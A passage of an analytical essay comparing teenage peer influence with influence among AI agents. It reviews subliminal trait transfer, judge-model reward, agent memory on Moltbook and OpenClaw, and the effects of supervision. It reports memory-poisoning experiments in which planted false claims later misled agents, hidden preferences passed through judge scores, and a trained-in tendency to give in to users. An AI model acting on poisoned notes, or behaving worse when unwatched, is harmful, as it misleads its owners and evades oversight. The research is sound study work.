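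### Repeated rounds

When a student model becomes the next teacher, a trait it picked up could fade, persist or grow. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* tested this with chains of models. Where a trait reached the first student, it faded slowly in later rounds but did not disappear. The paper also discusses another study, of seven traits, in which the traits faded or held steady in most runs. They grew stronger only in rare runs, in which the model's writing also got worse. That study used a judge model to score the traits, so the decay in the two studies can be compared only roughly.

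Even a small loss in each round adds up. If each student kept 90% of its teacher's trait, about 35% would remain after ten rounds, compared with about 90% if each kept 99%.

Repeatedly training models on one another's output can also cause model collapse, a loss of quality and variety. Mixing in real data can prevent this. It would probably also weaken a trait passed from one model to another, unless the real data encourages the same trait.

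Chains are a poor match for a group of friends because each model learns from one predecessor and nothing returns to the first teacher. In a group of models that train on one another's outputs, a trait could return to the model that introduced it, which is the kind of feedback the social multiplier describes. The chain experiments do not measure this feedback, so they cannot show whether mutual training would amplify a trait that fades in a chain.

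### Reward from other models

A friend who laughs at what a boy has just said rewards him for saying it but doesn't tell him what to say next. The closest equivalent in AI training is reinforcement learning in which another model judges the student model's answers.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), the student learned a judge's hidden preference from the judge's scores alone. Kim and Choi used GRPO, a standard training method. The student writes several answers to a request, and the judge scores each one. Training subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the standard deviation, and makes answers with above-average scores more likely.

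To a first approximation, the student's preference changes like this:

change in preference ≈ η × Cov(A, g)

Here A is an answer's standardized score, and g is how much more likely the student would be to write that answer if its own preference were slightly stronger. Cov is their covariance, which is positive when the two tend to be high together. Suppose a student with a slightly stronger preference for owls would write certain strings slightly more often, and the judge happens to give those strings slightly higher scores. Rewarding them then strengthens the student's preference for owls, even though there is no mention of owls in the strings or the scores.

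The signal is weak, because the part of the scores unrelated to the trait is 10 to 100 times larger than the part that reflects it. When Kim and Choi built judges with the same preference on another model, or with different training data, those judges favoured other strings and the researchers detected no transfer, though they could have missed a very small effect.

A judge can pass on its visible preferences without this match. GPT-4.1, which judged responses for the Olmo 3 preference data, came from a different developer than the model it helped to train, but its choices still made that model more likely to give in to users. Reward models built on Llama and Gemma also have different preferences, which they can reinforce in any student whose answers express them. These cases are closer to deviancy training, in which boys laugh at each other's talk about breaking rules, because both boys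 can hear what is being rewarded.

### Whether shared initialization is like kinship

The number experiments may suggest that a model most influences other models built from the same base, which may seem like its relatives. Tang and colleagues' table allows a rough test of this idea. Pythia models with the same random start but differently ordered data are a little like identical twins raised apart, while models with different random starts but the same data are more like unrelated children adopted into one home.

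In Pythia, the "twins" influenced each other more than the "adoptees" did, with a median shift of 6.0 points against 1.9. In OLMo, the adoptees influenced each other more, with a median shift of 3.4 points against 2.1. Whether two models were identical mattered a great deal in both families, but beyond that, more closely related models did not consistently have more influence. On-policy distillation weakens the comparison further, because teachers from other models often did better than teachers related to the student.

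Kinship is also mutual, whereas transfer between two models can be strong in one direction and weak in the other. Relatedness alone therefore cannot predict how much one model will learn from another. This does not rule out the comparison with kinship, since an older brother may influence a younger one more than the reverse.

The larger problem is that kinship has different effects in people and in models. Shared genes make relatives alike before they influence each other, and lead them to similar friends and habits. Nothing in the twin studies suggests that shared genes also let one twin acquire the other's tastes from unrelated material, so that a girl would come to like owls by copying out numbers her owl-loving twin had chosen. A student model can pick up a preference from such numbers when it shares a base model with its teacher, because the same changes to its weights affect both the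 numbers it produces and its preferences, much as in the toy model with two weights.

Teams of agents often consist of copies of one model. A developer who trains that model on the team's records risks passing on hidden traits, which passed most strongly through numbers when both models were the same. Research on adolescents cannot help to estimate that risk, because friends influence each other through words, actions and reactions that they can notice. It is more relevant to visible traits, which models can pick up from one another whether or not they share a base model.

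## Whether influence lasts without a persistent identity

Training can store a peer's influence in a model's weights, but developers do not train most agents on the messages they read. For those agents, lasting influence depends on what else carries over from one session to the next, whereas teenagers carry nearly everything over from one interaction to the next.

### What continuity does for a teenager

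When a boy laughs at a friend's story about shoplifting, he and his friends still remember it the next day. He now has a reputation to live up to, and he knows he will see them again in class.

Memory lets a group's influence continue after its members separate. At Dartmouth, first-year roommates affected whether students joined a fraternity or sorority, even though most roommates had moved apart by then.

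Reputation affects whom a teenager follows. In *Peer Contagion of Aggression and Health Risk Behavior Among Adolescent Males*, Cohen and Prinstein (2006) put 43 boys aged 16 and 17 in what looked like an online chat room with other students, who were fictitious and approved of aggressive and risky behaviour. When these students seemed popular, the boys agreed with them more in public and also took on more of their attitudes in private. Socially anxious boys followed popular and unpopular students alike. The sample is small, and the experiment does not show how long the new attitudes lasted.

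Expecting to meet again gives people a reason to keep to a group's rules. Suppose two people repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma, with 3 points each if both cooperate, 1 each if both cheat and 5 for cheating a cooperator. After each round they meet again with probability w, and each stops cooperating for good once the other has cheated. Cooperating then scores 3 / (1 − w) in total on average, and cheating scores 5 + w / (1 − w). Cheating scores higher only when w is below 0.5, unless the other person will not remember it, in which case it scores higher at any w.

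Resistance to peers also grows with age. In *Age Differences in Resistance to Peer Influence* (2007), Steinberg and Monahan pooled data on more than 3,600 people aged 10 to 30. Participants said which of two kinds of people they resembled, such as those who go along with friends to keep them happy or those who refuse. Resistance rose steadily between 14 and 18 but changed little before or after. Because participants described themselves, the rise may partly reflect older teenagers learning that independence sounds better.

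### What continues in an AI agent

An agent has several kinds of continuity, and they can come apart.

| What continues | How long it lasts | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | Every copy of the model |
| Context | Until the session ends | One agent in one session |
| Stored notes | Until someone edits or deletes them | Any agent that loads the file |
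| Instruction files, including the agent's persona | Until someone edits or deletes them | Any agent that loads the file |
| An account on a platform, with its posts and score | As long as the platform keeps it | Whoever can log in |

The persona is a short description of the agent's character and interests, which the owner usually writes.

*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how memory works in OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs a personal agent for its owner. At the start of a session, OpenClaw loads the persona, the instructions and a file of long-term notes into the model's context. Messages then build up until the session resets, and the program summarizes older ones when space runs short. Only what the agent or its owner has written to a file survives the reset. *Agents of Chaos*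 (2026), which reports experiments with OpenClaw, found the program's memory across sessions "fairly unreliable".

If an agent's identity is largely in its files, moving the files should move the identity. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a small social world of 50 agents. They all ran on the same Qwen model, but had different personas and wrote their own notes. When the researchers gave one agent another's persona, its behaviour moved about 60% of the way toward the other agent's. Swapping the notes instead had a slightly larger effect. The two shifts add up to more than 100%, probably because an agent's notes already reflect its persona.

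### When the peer is a copy

Even very similar friends are different people, but two agents with different names may run on the same weights and differ only in what they have read. One can then influence the other only through what is in its own context, for example by reporting a fact the other has not seen or by arguing in the style of its persona. When neither has anything to add, their agreement provides little more evidence than one answer would.

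An agent that reads ten agreeing comments usually cannot tell whether ten models wrote them or one. Concentrated ownership makes this worse. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) reports that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents registered on Moltbook, an average of 88 each. Li thinks one person ran the four accounts that wrote 32% of the comments in the site's early days.

When an agent runs as many copies, a peer's message affects only the copy that reads it, but a change to the shared weights affects every copy at once, including those that had no contact with the peer.

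### Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion site, modelled on Reddit, where AI agents post, comment and vote, and people are only supposed to read. It has thousands of topic forums, called submolts, and each agent earns a score called karma. After an owner installs a set of instructions from Moltbook, the agent visits the site on a schedule.

The agents posted and commented often but had little sustained contact with one another. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the platform's first 40 days. In 91.4% of the threads with comments, the author of the post never joined the discussion. Only 3.3% of the links between agents ran both ways, compared with 22% on Twitter and 30% to 60% in other online communities. Of the agents that had posted or commented at least five times, 92.7%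 had stopped by the end of that period. Most agents therefore had no stable group to belong to, regardless of how much they could remember.

### Three tests for socialization

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for lasting influence in Moltbook's data up to 8 February, which included 290,251 posts. They define AI socialization as a change in an agent's observable behaviour that results from sustained interaction in a society of AI agents, excluding changes that would have happened anyway. They converted each post into an embedding and ran three tests.

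The drift test covers agents with at least ten posts. It splits each agent's posts into an earlier and a later half, averages the embeddings in each half, and measures the distance between the averages:

drift = 1 − similarity(early average, late average)

Most agents drifted only a little and in no common direction, moving away from the average of all Moltbook posts as often as toward it. The most active agents drifted least, which Li and colleagues see as a sign of inertia. But an average of 100 posts is less noisy than an average of five, so active agents would appear to drift less even if they actually drifted as much as the others.

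The feedback test measured whether agents wrote more of what other agents voted for. The researchers took ten consecutive posts from one agent, picked out the three highest-scoring and three lowest-scoring, and compared the agent's next ten posts with both groups. If the next ten were 0.05 closer to the popular posts than the first ten were, and 0.03 further from the unpopular ones, the agent's net progress was 0.08. For a baseline, the researchers shuffled the scores among the posts and repeated the calculation. The real results centred on zero and almost completely overlapped with the shuffled ones.

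The interaction test checks whether an agent's posts become more like another agent's post after it comments on that post. It compares the agent's own posts from before and after the comment, for example 20 on each side. If their similarity to the other agent's post rises from 0.30 to 0.34, the cause could be influence, or the whole site could have started discussing the same subject. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation with random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. Again, the real changes centred on zero and looked much like the changes calculated with random posts.

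The baselines are a strength because they remove the effect of shared news and fashions, but the tests could easily miss influence. More than half of Moltbook's posts received no upvotes, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues, so the "popular" and "unpopular" posts in a group of ten may often have had nearly the same score. An agent needs 40 posts to fill both sides of the interaction test, while the average author in the data wrote about 7.5. The embeddings also mostly capture a post's topic, so they might hardly change if an agent kept writing about cryptocurrency but became more willing to deceive people.

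Li and colleagues also looked for shared reputations by publishing 45 posts that asked agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Fifteen received comments, and only one drew recommendations of accounts or posts that existed. Different agents had the most influence from day to day, measured by who commented on whom. Teenagers usually know who is popular at school, but Moltbook's agents seem to have had no common knowledge of who was influential.

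### What MoltNet found

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reached a more positive conclusion from data on 148,335 agents up to 28 February. It reports that agents respond to upvotes, follow their communities' norms and drift from their personas.

For upvotes, the measure was the share of an agent's posts that came after its most popular one. This share was about 60% for agents with the most karma and fell to about 35% for those with little. But if the most popular post came at a random point, about half of an agent's posts would follow it on average. A share of 60% could also mean that agents with high karma succeeded early, when the site was new and attention was easier to get.

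To measure drift, Feng and colleagues compared 9,214 agents' posts with their personas. Average similarity fell from 0.345 before each agent's most popular post to 0.256 after it, and 71% of the agents moved away from their persona. Feng and colleagues attribute this to social reward, but they do not compare it with the change around a randomly chosen post. Similarity was falling anyway, with the running average for posts and comments dropping from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh among agents active for at least a week. Agents often begin by introducing themselves, which would make their earliest posts unusually close to their personas.

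Agents also published short blocks of code to claim units of a Moltbook cryptocurrency. These token posts made up 57% of all posts in the data, and 356,389 appeared on 9 February alone. An agent that had a popular post in January and claimed tokens in February would seem to post more after its success and to abandon its persona, even if votes had no effect on it. The selection rules that Feng and colleagues describe for the persona comparison do not exclude token posts.

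Most agents may not have had much of a persona to lose. The researchers paired posts and comments with the personas of random agents, and set a threshold that only 5% of these pairs would pass by chance. When paired with their own agent's persona, 5.8% of posts and 11% of comments passed.

The evidence for norms comes from grouping similar posts in each of 189 busy submolts. A language model classified 130 of them as having at least one clear recurring pattern. Agents complained when token posts spread into forums on other subjects, and these complaints made up 305 of the 886 posts that discussed the tokens. The complaints show that agents responded to what others wrote. The recurring patterns are weaker evidence, because agents with the same model and instructions could produce them without reading one another's posts.

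### How both studies can be right

The studies use the word "influence" for different things.

| | Li and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data end | 8 February, before the flood of token posts | 28 February |
| Effect of votes | Whether later posts resemble the agent's own popular posts | Whether the agent posts more, and less like its persona |
| Effect of peers | Whether an agent's posts move toward a post it commented on | Whether posts in a community share a pattern |
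| Baseline for change over time | Shuffled votes and random posts from the same day | None |

These results are compatible. An agent can post more often without changing what it writes about, or move away from its persona without moving toward its peers, and a forum can have a recognizable style even if none of its members has changed. Only the tests with baselines bear directly on whether peers changed the agents, and they found no effect, with the limits already described.

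### Whether the agents kept any memory

Li and colleagues list memory as a feature of Moltbook's agents, but Zerhoudi and colleagues write that the agents had no persistent memory across sessions.

The way OpenClaw works largely resolves this. Its agents could remember things by keeping notes, but what they read on Moltbook entered those notes only if the agent, its owner or an automatic step before the program shortened the context saved it. The routine that Moltbook asked agents to add to their schedules, as quoted by Zerhoudi and colleagues, had them record the time of their last visit.

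A session could also outlast a single visit. Zhang and colleagues explain that OpenClaw ran its scheduled checks in the same session as the owner's conversations, so a post from the morning could still be in the context that afternoon. A daily or idle reset would remove it. Not every agent worked this way, since *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes agents that ran on various programs and had their main jobs elsewhere.

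Most agents therefore probably had memory but used little of it for Moltbook. Studies of the site rely on public posts rather than the agents' own files, so they cannot show how many agents kept notes about their peers.

### How far people steered the posts

Human owners complicate both studies. An owner pleased with a popular post may tell the agent to write more, which would look like the agent responding to votes. A script that posts the same advertisement all day would look like inertia, because it cannot respond to anything.

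Ning Li tried to distinguish human from autonomous activity by the timing of posts. An agent that follows its schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, and an owner who steps in should make those intervals less regular. Ning Li measured irregularity as the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. Four gaps of 4 hours give 0, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give about 1.3. Of the 9,838 authors with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Ning Li counts as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which counts as human-influenced.

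These figures are not reliable estimates of who was in control. If an agent checks the site on a perfect schedule but posts on only a fraction p of its visits, chosen at random, its score is √(1 − p). An agent that posts on half of its visits therefore scores 0.71 and is not classified as autonomous, even though nobody has intervened. Random skipping cannot push the score above 1, but an outage or a burst of automated posts can. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents that were still running, and about a quarter of these agents' gaps between posts were shorter than a second, which is too fast for a person typing.

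Ning Li's main check uses an outage after which owners had to log their agents in again. Irregular agents made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, which Ning Li takes to mean that people returned first. But Ning Li also attributes a rise in regular posting after the outage to scheduled agents returning before their owners. The date the outage ended is uncertain too. Ning Li says the site came back on 3 February, but Li and colleagues recorded nearly 20,000 active agents on 2 February.

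Other evidence of human involvement is stronger. A security flaw let people post as any agent, and researchers found that several famous screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. People clearly steered a good deal of what happened on Moltbook, but no one has a reliable estimate of how much. The site is therefore a poor place to measure how agents influence one another, and controlled experiments are more informative.

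### Experiments that vary memory

Zhang and colleagues built a private copy of Moltbook and planted false claims on it, such as praise for a software version with a known security hole. Five OpenClaw agents with different personas, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, read the posts during their scheduled checks. After some unrelated work, the owner either asked each agent, with varying insistence, to save its notes or did not ask. The researchers then started a new session and gave the agent a task where the false claim mattered.

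| What the owner asked for | Claim saved | Agent misled later | Misled later, with web search available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| To jot down anything interesting | 27% | 18% | 11% |
| To save what it had learned | 40% | 24% | 11% |
| To save everything important | 64% | 42% | 22% |
| To review the whole session and save useful findings | 91% | 76% | 42% |

Without saved notes, the influence did not last beyond the session in any of the 45 combinations of five agents and nine claims. With so few combinations, a true rate of a few per cent could still produce that result. By contrast, dividing the third column by the second suggests that between 61% and 83% of saved claims later misled the agent.

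Saving a claim may even strengthen its influence. In a separate test within one session, agents acted on the same kind of post 47% of the time on average, compared with 76% in the last row. Zhang and colleagues point out that a note can lose its source. A stranger's post then looks like something the agent already knew.

In the test within one session, unanimous agreement in the comments also did more to make agents believe a claim than having a moderator as the author, and one doubtful comment sharply reduced the effect. The agent with a sceptical persona was misled 17% of the time, and the one with a bold persona 61%. An owner can change an agent's resistance to its peers by editing a paragraph of its persona, whereas teenagers take years to become more resistant.

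These were factual claims rather than values. Other experiments are closer to social behaviour, and in them more memory does not always lead to more influence.

Hishiki and Arita (2026), in *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, had agents play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Even a little memory sharply reduced cooperation, although by the earlier calculation it should have helped. With longer memories, stable groups of cooperators gave way to scattered defectors. Remembering past games evidently does not help if it leads the model to distrust everyone.

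Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran a naming game among 16 agents that remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 rounds. Each agent played only with its three neighbours. In networks where any two agents were a few steps apart, longer memory slowed the group's progress toward a stable state. In more clustered networks, longer memory sped up that progress, but the group settled into factions that used different names. Memory can thus help a local clique keep its habit despite the influence of everyone else.

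An agent's reputation can also last without the agent remembering anything. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026), a program recorded how useful each peer had been to each agent. The researchers compared the correct records with no records and with records shuffled among the peers. The records changed whom the agents consulted, but the researchers detected no improvement in the agents' answers.

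Agents may settle on regular partners when they have notes, private messages and the same peers every day. Alisch and colleagues ran such a world ten times from the same starting point. Agents first contacted many others and then kept to a few, and some of the same pairs formed again and again. A similar and strongly expressed tone in the first two hours of contact helped predict which pairs would last, while similar personas did little to predict it. Even an established pair had only about an 81% chance of continuing from one hour to the next, which implies roughly five more hours on average. The researchers did not run this world without memory, so the private messages or the small population, rather than memory, may explain the difference from Moltbook.

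The experiments suggest that the lack of a persistent identity weakens peer influence most when an agent meets a peer once and carries nothing into its next session. It matters much less when the agent keeps notes, or when the platform keeps showing it the same peers and their records. Harris's theory requires only that a learner identify with a category, and an instruction file can give an agent that identity at the start of every session.

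### When the record becomes training data

The text an agent writes may outlast its context. Suppose 10,000 agents on one model read a popular claim on a site and repeat it in their replies, but none of them saves it. The next day, they all start unaffected. If the developer trains the next model on those replies, every agent on that model may start out with the claim, including agents that never visited the site. Nothing comparable happens to teenagers, because conversations among classmates don't determine what every other child starts out believing.

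Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) tried a small version of this in *The Moltbook Files*, fine-tuning a Qwen model on about 232,000 Moltbook posts. They then tested it on questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. With the heaviest training, its score fell from 36.6% to 18.7%, while the score of the same model trained on an equal number of Reddit posts fell to 21.4%. With the lightest training, the Reddit model did slightly worse than the Moltbook one. Ratings of how well the models' answers fitted human values also fell by similar amounts in several comparisons.

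The damage therefore seems to come from training on social media posts in general, not from anything agents had taught one another. But Brach and colleagues did not test whether the model had picked up attitudes common on Moltbook, such as enthusiasm for its cryptocurrency. To isolate peer influence, researchers could train one copy of the model on logs from agents in contact and another on logs from the same agents working apart.

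Training on logs makes peer influence lasting only if the logs contain it and the developer doesn't filter it out. Most contact between agents on Moltbook is shallow and one-off, so its logs would contain little peer influence. Logs from teams whose agents adjust to one another for weeks could contain much more. Once training has changed the model's weights, the influence lasts until the developer trains it away or replaces the model, even if no agent still has notes about the peers it came from.

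## Supervision by parents and by developers

Agents that talk mainly to one another may resemble unsupervised teenagers more after deployment than during training. Developers have more control over a model during training than any parent has over a child, but deployed agents may exchange messages that no person ever reads.

### Time without adults

*Routine Activities and Individual Deviant Behavior* (Osgood, Wilson and colleagues, 1996) argues that some situations tempt almost anyone to misbehave. The temptation should be greatest when young people are together with nothing planned and no authority figure present. Friends make misbehaviour easier, for instance by supplying drugs or keeping a lookout, and more rewarding, because they are an audience. An authority figure is anyone whose role obliges them to step in, such as a parent, coach or shop assistant. A planned activity often brings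 such a person along and leaves less time to misbehave.

This can happen even if friends have no lasting influence. The temptation ends when the evening does. In Dishion's deviancy training, by contrast, friends' laughter makes a boy more delinquent for years.

Osgood and colleagues analysed surveys that about 1,800 Americans answered up to five times between the ages of 18 and 26. They compared each person only with the same person at other times, so stable differences in character or upbringing cannot explain the results. When people spent more time riding around in cars, seeing friends, going to parties or going out in the evening, they tended to commit more crimes, drink more heavily, use more drugs and drive more dangerously. Of the 20 associations between these activities and kinds of misbehaviour, 19 were positive. Dates and trips to the cinema, which are social but planned, had no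 consistent link with misbehaviour.

The effect was sizeable only for drinking. Changes in 13 everyday activities accounted for about 11% of the variation in a person's heavy drinking over time, but only about 2% of the variation in crime and 1% in dangerous driving. The researchers also inferred from the type of activity whether adults were likely to be present. Someone who starts drinking more for another reason may also then go to more parties.

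Buil-Gil, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Unstructured spare time as an international predictor of adolescent crime*, studied 58,425 pupils aged 13 to 17 in cities in 21 countries. Pupils spent an average of 0.7 hours a day hanging about in streets and shopping centres, going to evening parties or skipping class. Those who spent about 1.4 hours more than others had 1.70 times the odds of having committed an offence in the past year, after the researchers accounted for self-control, morals and delinquent friends. A comparable increase in parental control was associated with 0.60 times the odds, about as strong a link in the other direction. But a single survey cannot show what came first, and skipping class is already a form of misbehaviour.

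Unsupervised time with peers may have lasting effects as well as immediate ones. *Beyond the Situation* reports that adolescents who spend more time hanging out with peers tend to have a more short-term outlook later, though their peers may not be the cause.

### How parental monitoring works

Teenagers whose parents keep track of them drink less and use fewer drugs, but it is hard to tell whether the monitoring is the reason. Stattin and Kerr showed in 2000 that most studies of "monitoring" had measured how much parents knew, and that parents learned this mainly because their children told them. A teenager with nothing to hide will probably tell more, so good behaviour may be the cause of the parents' knowledge rather than the result of it.

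Pelham, Tapert and colleagues (2022), in *Parental knowledge/monitoring and adolescent substance use*, point out that families with close monitoring may differ from other families in many other ways. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by checking whether a teenager's substance use changes when monitoring does. Alexander, Freis and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating longitudinal relationships between parental monitoring and substance use*, surveyed 670 adolescent twins for up to two years. At the start, twins whose parents knew more about their lives drank less and used less cannabis, with correlations between −0.24 and −0.29. But changes in parents' knowledge did not significantly correlate with changes in substance use, and Alexander and colleagues concluded that the relationship may not be causal.

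If monitoring works, it may be because teenagers expect their parents to find out. *How Does Parental Monitoring Reduce Adolescent Substance Use?* (2024) compares this explanation with another, that watchful parents catch and punish more, using a survey of 4,503 teenagers aged 11 to 15. According to HealthDay's *A Parent's Watchful Eye Does Keep Kids From Drugs, Alcohol*, the researchers found no evidence that monitoring made teenagers more likely to get caught. But some teenagers had turned down a chance to drink or use drugs because they were afraid their parents would find out, and use would have been 40% higher if they hadn't. This figure relies on teenagers' own explanations of why they held back. Nearly 4% of the teenagers surveyed had used alcohol or drugs in the past month, so use would still have been uncommon if it were 40% higher.

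Aks, Schwarz-Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge?*, also argue that monitoring can work even when parents learn nothing from it, as when a parent turns on location tracking on a child's phone but never looks at it. In the three studies they reviewed, parents' knowledge accounted for only 6% to 34% of monitoring's effect where they could calculate a share. They could not calculate one when the effect through knowledge and the remaining effect had opposite signs. In the largest study, more monitoring was associated with more substance use once the researchers held parents' knowledge constant, which may be because parents check more often on children they already suspect.

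### Parental control in 22 schools

Parents might reduce their children's drinking without making them less open to their friends' influence. McCann, Jordan and colleagues (2019) tested these two effects separately in *Longitudinal Social Network Analysis of Peer, Family, and School Contextual Influences*. Every year from age 11 to 15, they asked 3,220 pupils at 22 schools in and around Belfast how often they drank, who their friends were and how much control their parents had over them.

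McCann and colleagues found that pupils moved toward their friends' drinking levels (coefficient 0.46, 95% interval 0.38 to 0.54). They found no clear sign that parental control changed this influence (estimated effect 0.10, interval −0.09 to 0.30), but the interval is too wide to rule it out. Sorjonen and colleagues doubt that the kind of network model used in the study can fully separate influence from other causes.

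Parental control did affect who became friends. Pupils with strict parents had about 10% lower odds than average of befriending pupils with lenient parents, while pupils with lenient parents had about 11% higher odds than average of befriending one another. Parents may therefore have more effect on which peers influence a child than on how strong that influence is. *Theory for How Parental Monitoring Changes Youth Behavior* lists affecting a child's choice of peers among nine ways that monitoring might work.

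Teenagers also influenced their parents. Parental control tended to fall when pupils drank more, perhaps because parents gave up. Pupils also grew more like their friends in how much they kept from their parents, so a peer group can weaken the supervision of its members.

### What developers control in training

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts Harris's view that parents have little lasting effect on personality. He thinks this is partly because they control so little of what a child finds rewarding. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he imagines a child who enjoys defiant thoughts and may have 3,000 of them a day, each rewarding in itself. The parents can offer praise a few times a day, without knowing what the child is thinking, and the child may not want their praise.

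A developer is in a much stronger position than a parent. It chooses the text a model learns from and decides which answers earn a high score. Each score changes the weights, and the model has no separate tastes that could make it indifferent to the reward. The developer can also compare several versions, release one and discard the others.

The Olmo experiment shows how much this control can achieve. Swapping the labels for better and worse answers was enough to turn a model that often gave in to users into one that almost never did. Parents cannot do the equivalent, which would be raising the same child again with the rewards reversed.

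But developers may not know what a model will learn from their choices. Olmo's developers chose its preference data themselves, and the model still picked up a habit that appeared in none of the examples. Parents learn much of what they know about their children from the children themselves, while developers learn about a model mainly by testing it. They may therefore release a model without noticing a habit they did not test for.

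The supervisor in training may also be another model, as GPT-4.1 was for part of the Olmo data. Such a judge acts as an authority figure but is in other ways closer to a peer. Kim and Choi's student model picked up a judge's hidden preference from the judge's scores alone, and leading models tend to make similar errors when they judge answers. If the judge and the student share a blind spot, training can reward a mistake that a person would have caught. People still choose the judge and can check a sample of its scores, but the quality of the supervision then depends on how well they check.

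### Viteri and Byrnes on raising an AI

If developers have so much control, they might be able to give an AI a good upbringing. In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Scott Viteri imagines an AI with something like a human childhood, including a loving family and other children to get along with. He argues that for a sufficiently capable AI, the training data and training procedure (nurture) would matter more than things like the chips, the basic learning algorithm and the architecture (nature).

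Viteri's main argument is that only a narrow range of minds work well. Separately trained image-recognition networks, for example, tend to develop similar detectors for curves. Values are made of concepts, so he thinks that whatever makes capable minds share concepts should also push them toward similar values. He expects that if octopuses had invented modern AI, they would have developed reasonably human values through the huge scale of cooperation they would have needed first. He does not find this reassuring, because an AI could become dangerous long before such pressures made it kind.

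Byrnes replied in the comments that an agent learns nothing from a home until something determines how events there become rewards or errors. He described a program that has the same loving family a child would have, but wanders around the house until it finds a chess set, then plays against itself for ten years and learns only chess.

He made the same point about peers. Children, like many animals, have an inborn drive to play, so adults usually don't have to make them play together. An AI without that drive would not have a human-like childhood, even in a room full of children. If a programmer gave it the drive, part of what Viteri credits to nurture would come from the AI's nature.

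Viteri answered that an AI might learn to play because playing is useful. He proposed what he called a kindergarten phase, in which several language models exchange messages while each also trains on text from the internet. Other models would communicate with a model that did so honestly and efficiently, and their messages would help it predict its own text. Byrnes objected that these models, unlike children, would already have learned from vast amounts of human writing. Children can even create a language without one to copy, as they did with Nicaraguan Sign Language. Viteri suspected that models could do this too, but he had no experiment to show it.

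Byrnes then asked about an AI that worked exactly like a sociopath's brain and grew up in a loving home. Viteri agreed that it would become a sociopath and narrowed his claim, saying that nurture matters more only above some level of competence. Byrnes replied that cruel people can be very competent.

This dispute is partly about definitions. Viteri's definition of nurture includes the reward in training, but Byrnes would count a built-in motive as nature. The distinction matters less for supervision, because a developer can set both, while parents don't choose their child's drives or most of what the child finds rewarding.

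Byrnes's argument weakens the comparison with adolescents on one point. Teenagers seek out their friends, often against their parents' wishes, whereas agents usually meet because someone has connected them. Agents can still influence one another once connected. In the naming games, they settled on a common name although nobody had given them a reason to agree.

### Agents at work

How closely a group of agents resembles unsupervised teenagers depends on its task and on who can see its messages. A team that writes software has a definite job and a lead agent, so it is more like a school club. But if the lead is also a model and no person reads the messages, it is like a school club with no adult present. Moltbook, where agents could post about almost anything, was more like a group of teenagers out for the evening.

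A company could have read all of Moltbook, though no one person could. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected about 8 million posts and comments over 40 days, or about 200,000 a day. At five seconds each, 35 people working eight-hour days could have read them all. A platform can also store every message and search it later, which parents can't do with their children's conversations. The company that trained an agent's model may not have the same access, especially if the agent runs on its owner's computer.

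The agents did little to supervise one another. Only 1,084 of the 6.7 million comments received a downvote. Zerhoudi and colleagues also classified about 2.5 million posts and comments by how harmful they were. The ten authors with the most harmful content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. This looks a little like friends laughing at talk about breaking rules, but the votes may be weaker evidence of approval than laughter, because agents rarely downvoted anything and many upvotes may have gone to the authors' harmless posts.

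Monitoring may deter teenagers even when their parents never look. Researchers could test this in agents by giving two copies of a team the same work and telling one that a person will read every message. If that team behaves better, the expectation of monitoring has an effect, and agents may behave worse at work than in tests where something suggests that a person is watching.

### Changes to Moltbook's rules

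Most of Moltbook's agents regularly fetched a checklist file from the site and carried it out. Other files described and limited what the agents could do. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 old versions of these files, identified six changes and compared activity before and after each one.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day | No visible effect |
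| 5 February | Agents check the site every 30 minutes instead of every 4 hours | Share of posts with a comment fell from 90% to 32% |
| 8 February | Limits on posts, comments and new communities in an agent's first 24 hours | Average first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 14 February | Rule against promoting cryptocurrency in the main forum | Cryptocurrency posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
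| 25 February | Puzzles to verify posts, and looser rules about following others | Posts rose by 160%, and the share marked as spam rose from 8% to 16% |
| About 1 March | New, shorter checklist | Posts fell by 48% |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits changed behaviour at once, while agents ignored soft guidance until it became an explicit step in the checklist. It is plausible that hard limits work, because a server can block an agent's next comment without the agent's cooperation, whereas a teenager can break a curfew. But the figures support the conclusion less clearly than they seem to, because the whole site changed at the same time and there was no comparison group.

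The limits set on 8 February allowed new agents 3 posts and 20 comments. Their average number of posts fell only from 3.78 to 3.57, which is still above the limit. Their other actions, mostly comments, fell from about 29 to 0.4. A limit of 20 comments does not explain so large a drop. A few days later, agents began to flood the site with automated posts, and comments across the site fell below 10,000 a day. Many of the newcomers may have come only to post tokens, not for discussion.

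The rule about cryptocurrency has a similar problem. Cryptocurrency posts on the main forum fell by 83% after the rule, but their share of all posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, which implies that other posts fell by about 79%. The rule was also only a line in an instruction file, so it was closer to guidance than to a limit. After the changes of 25 February, cryptocurrency's share rose to 53%.

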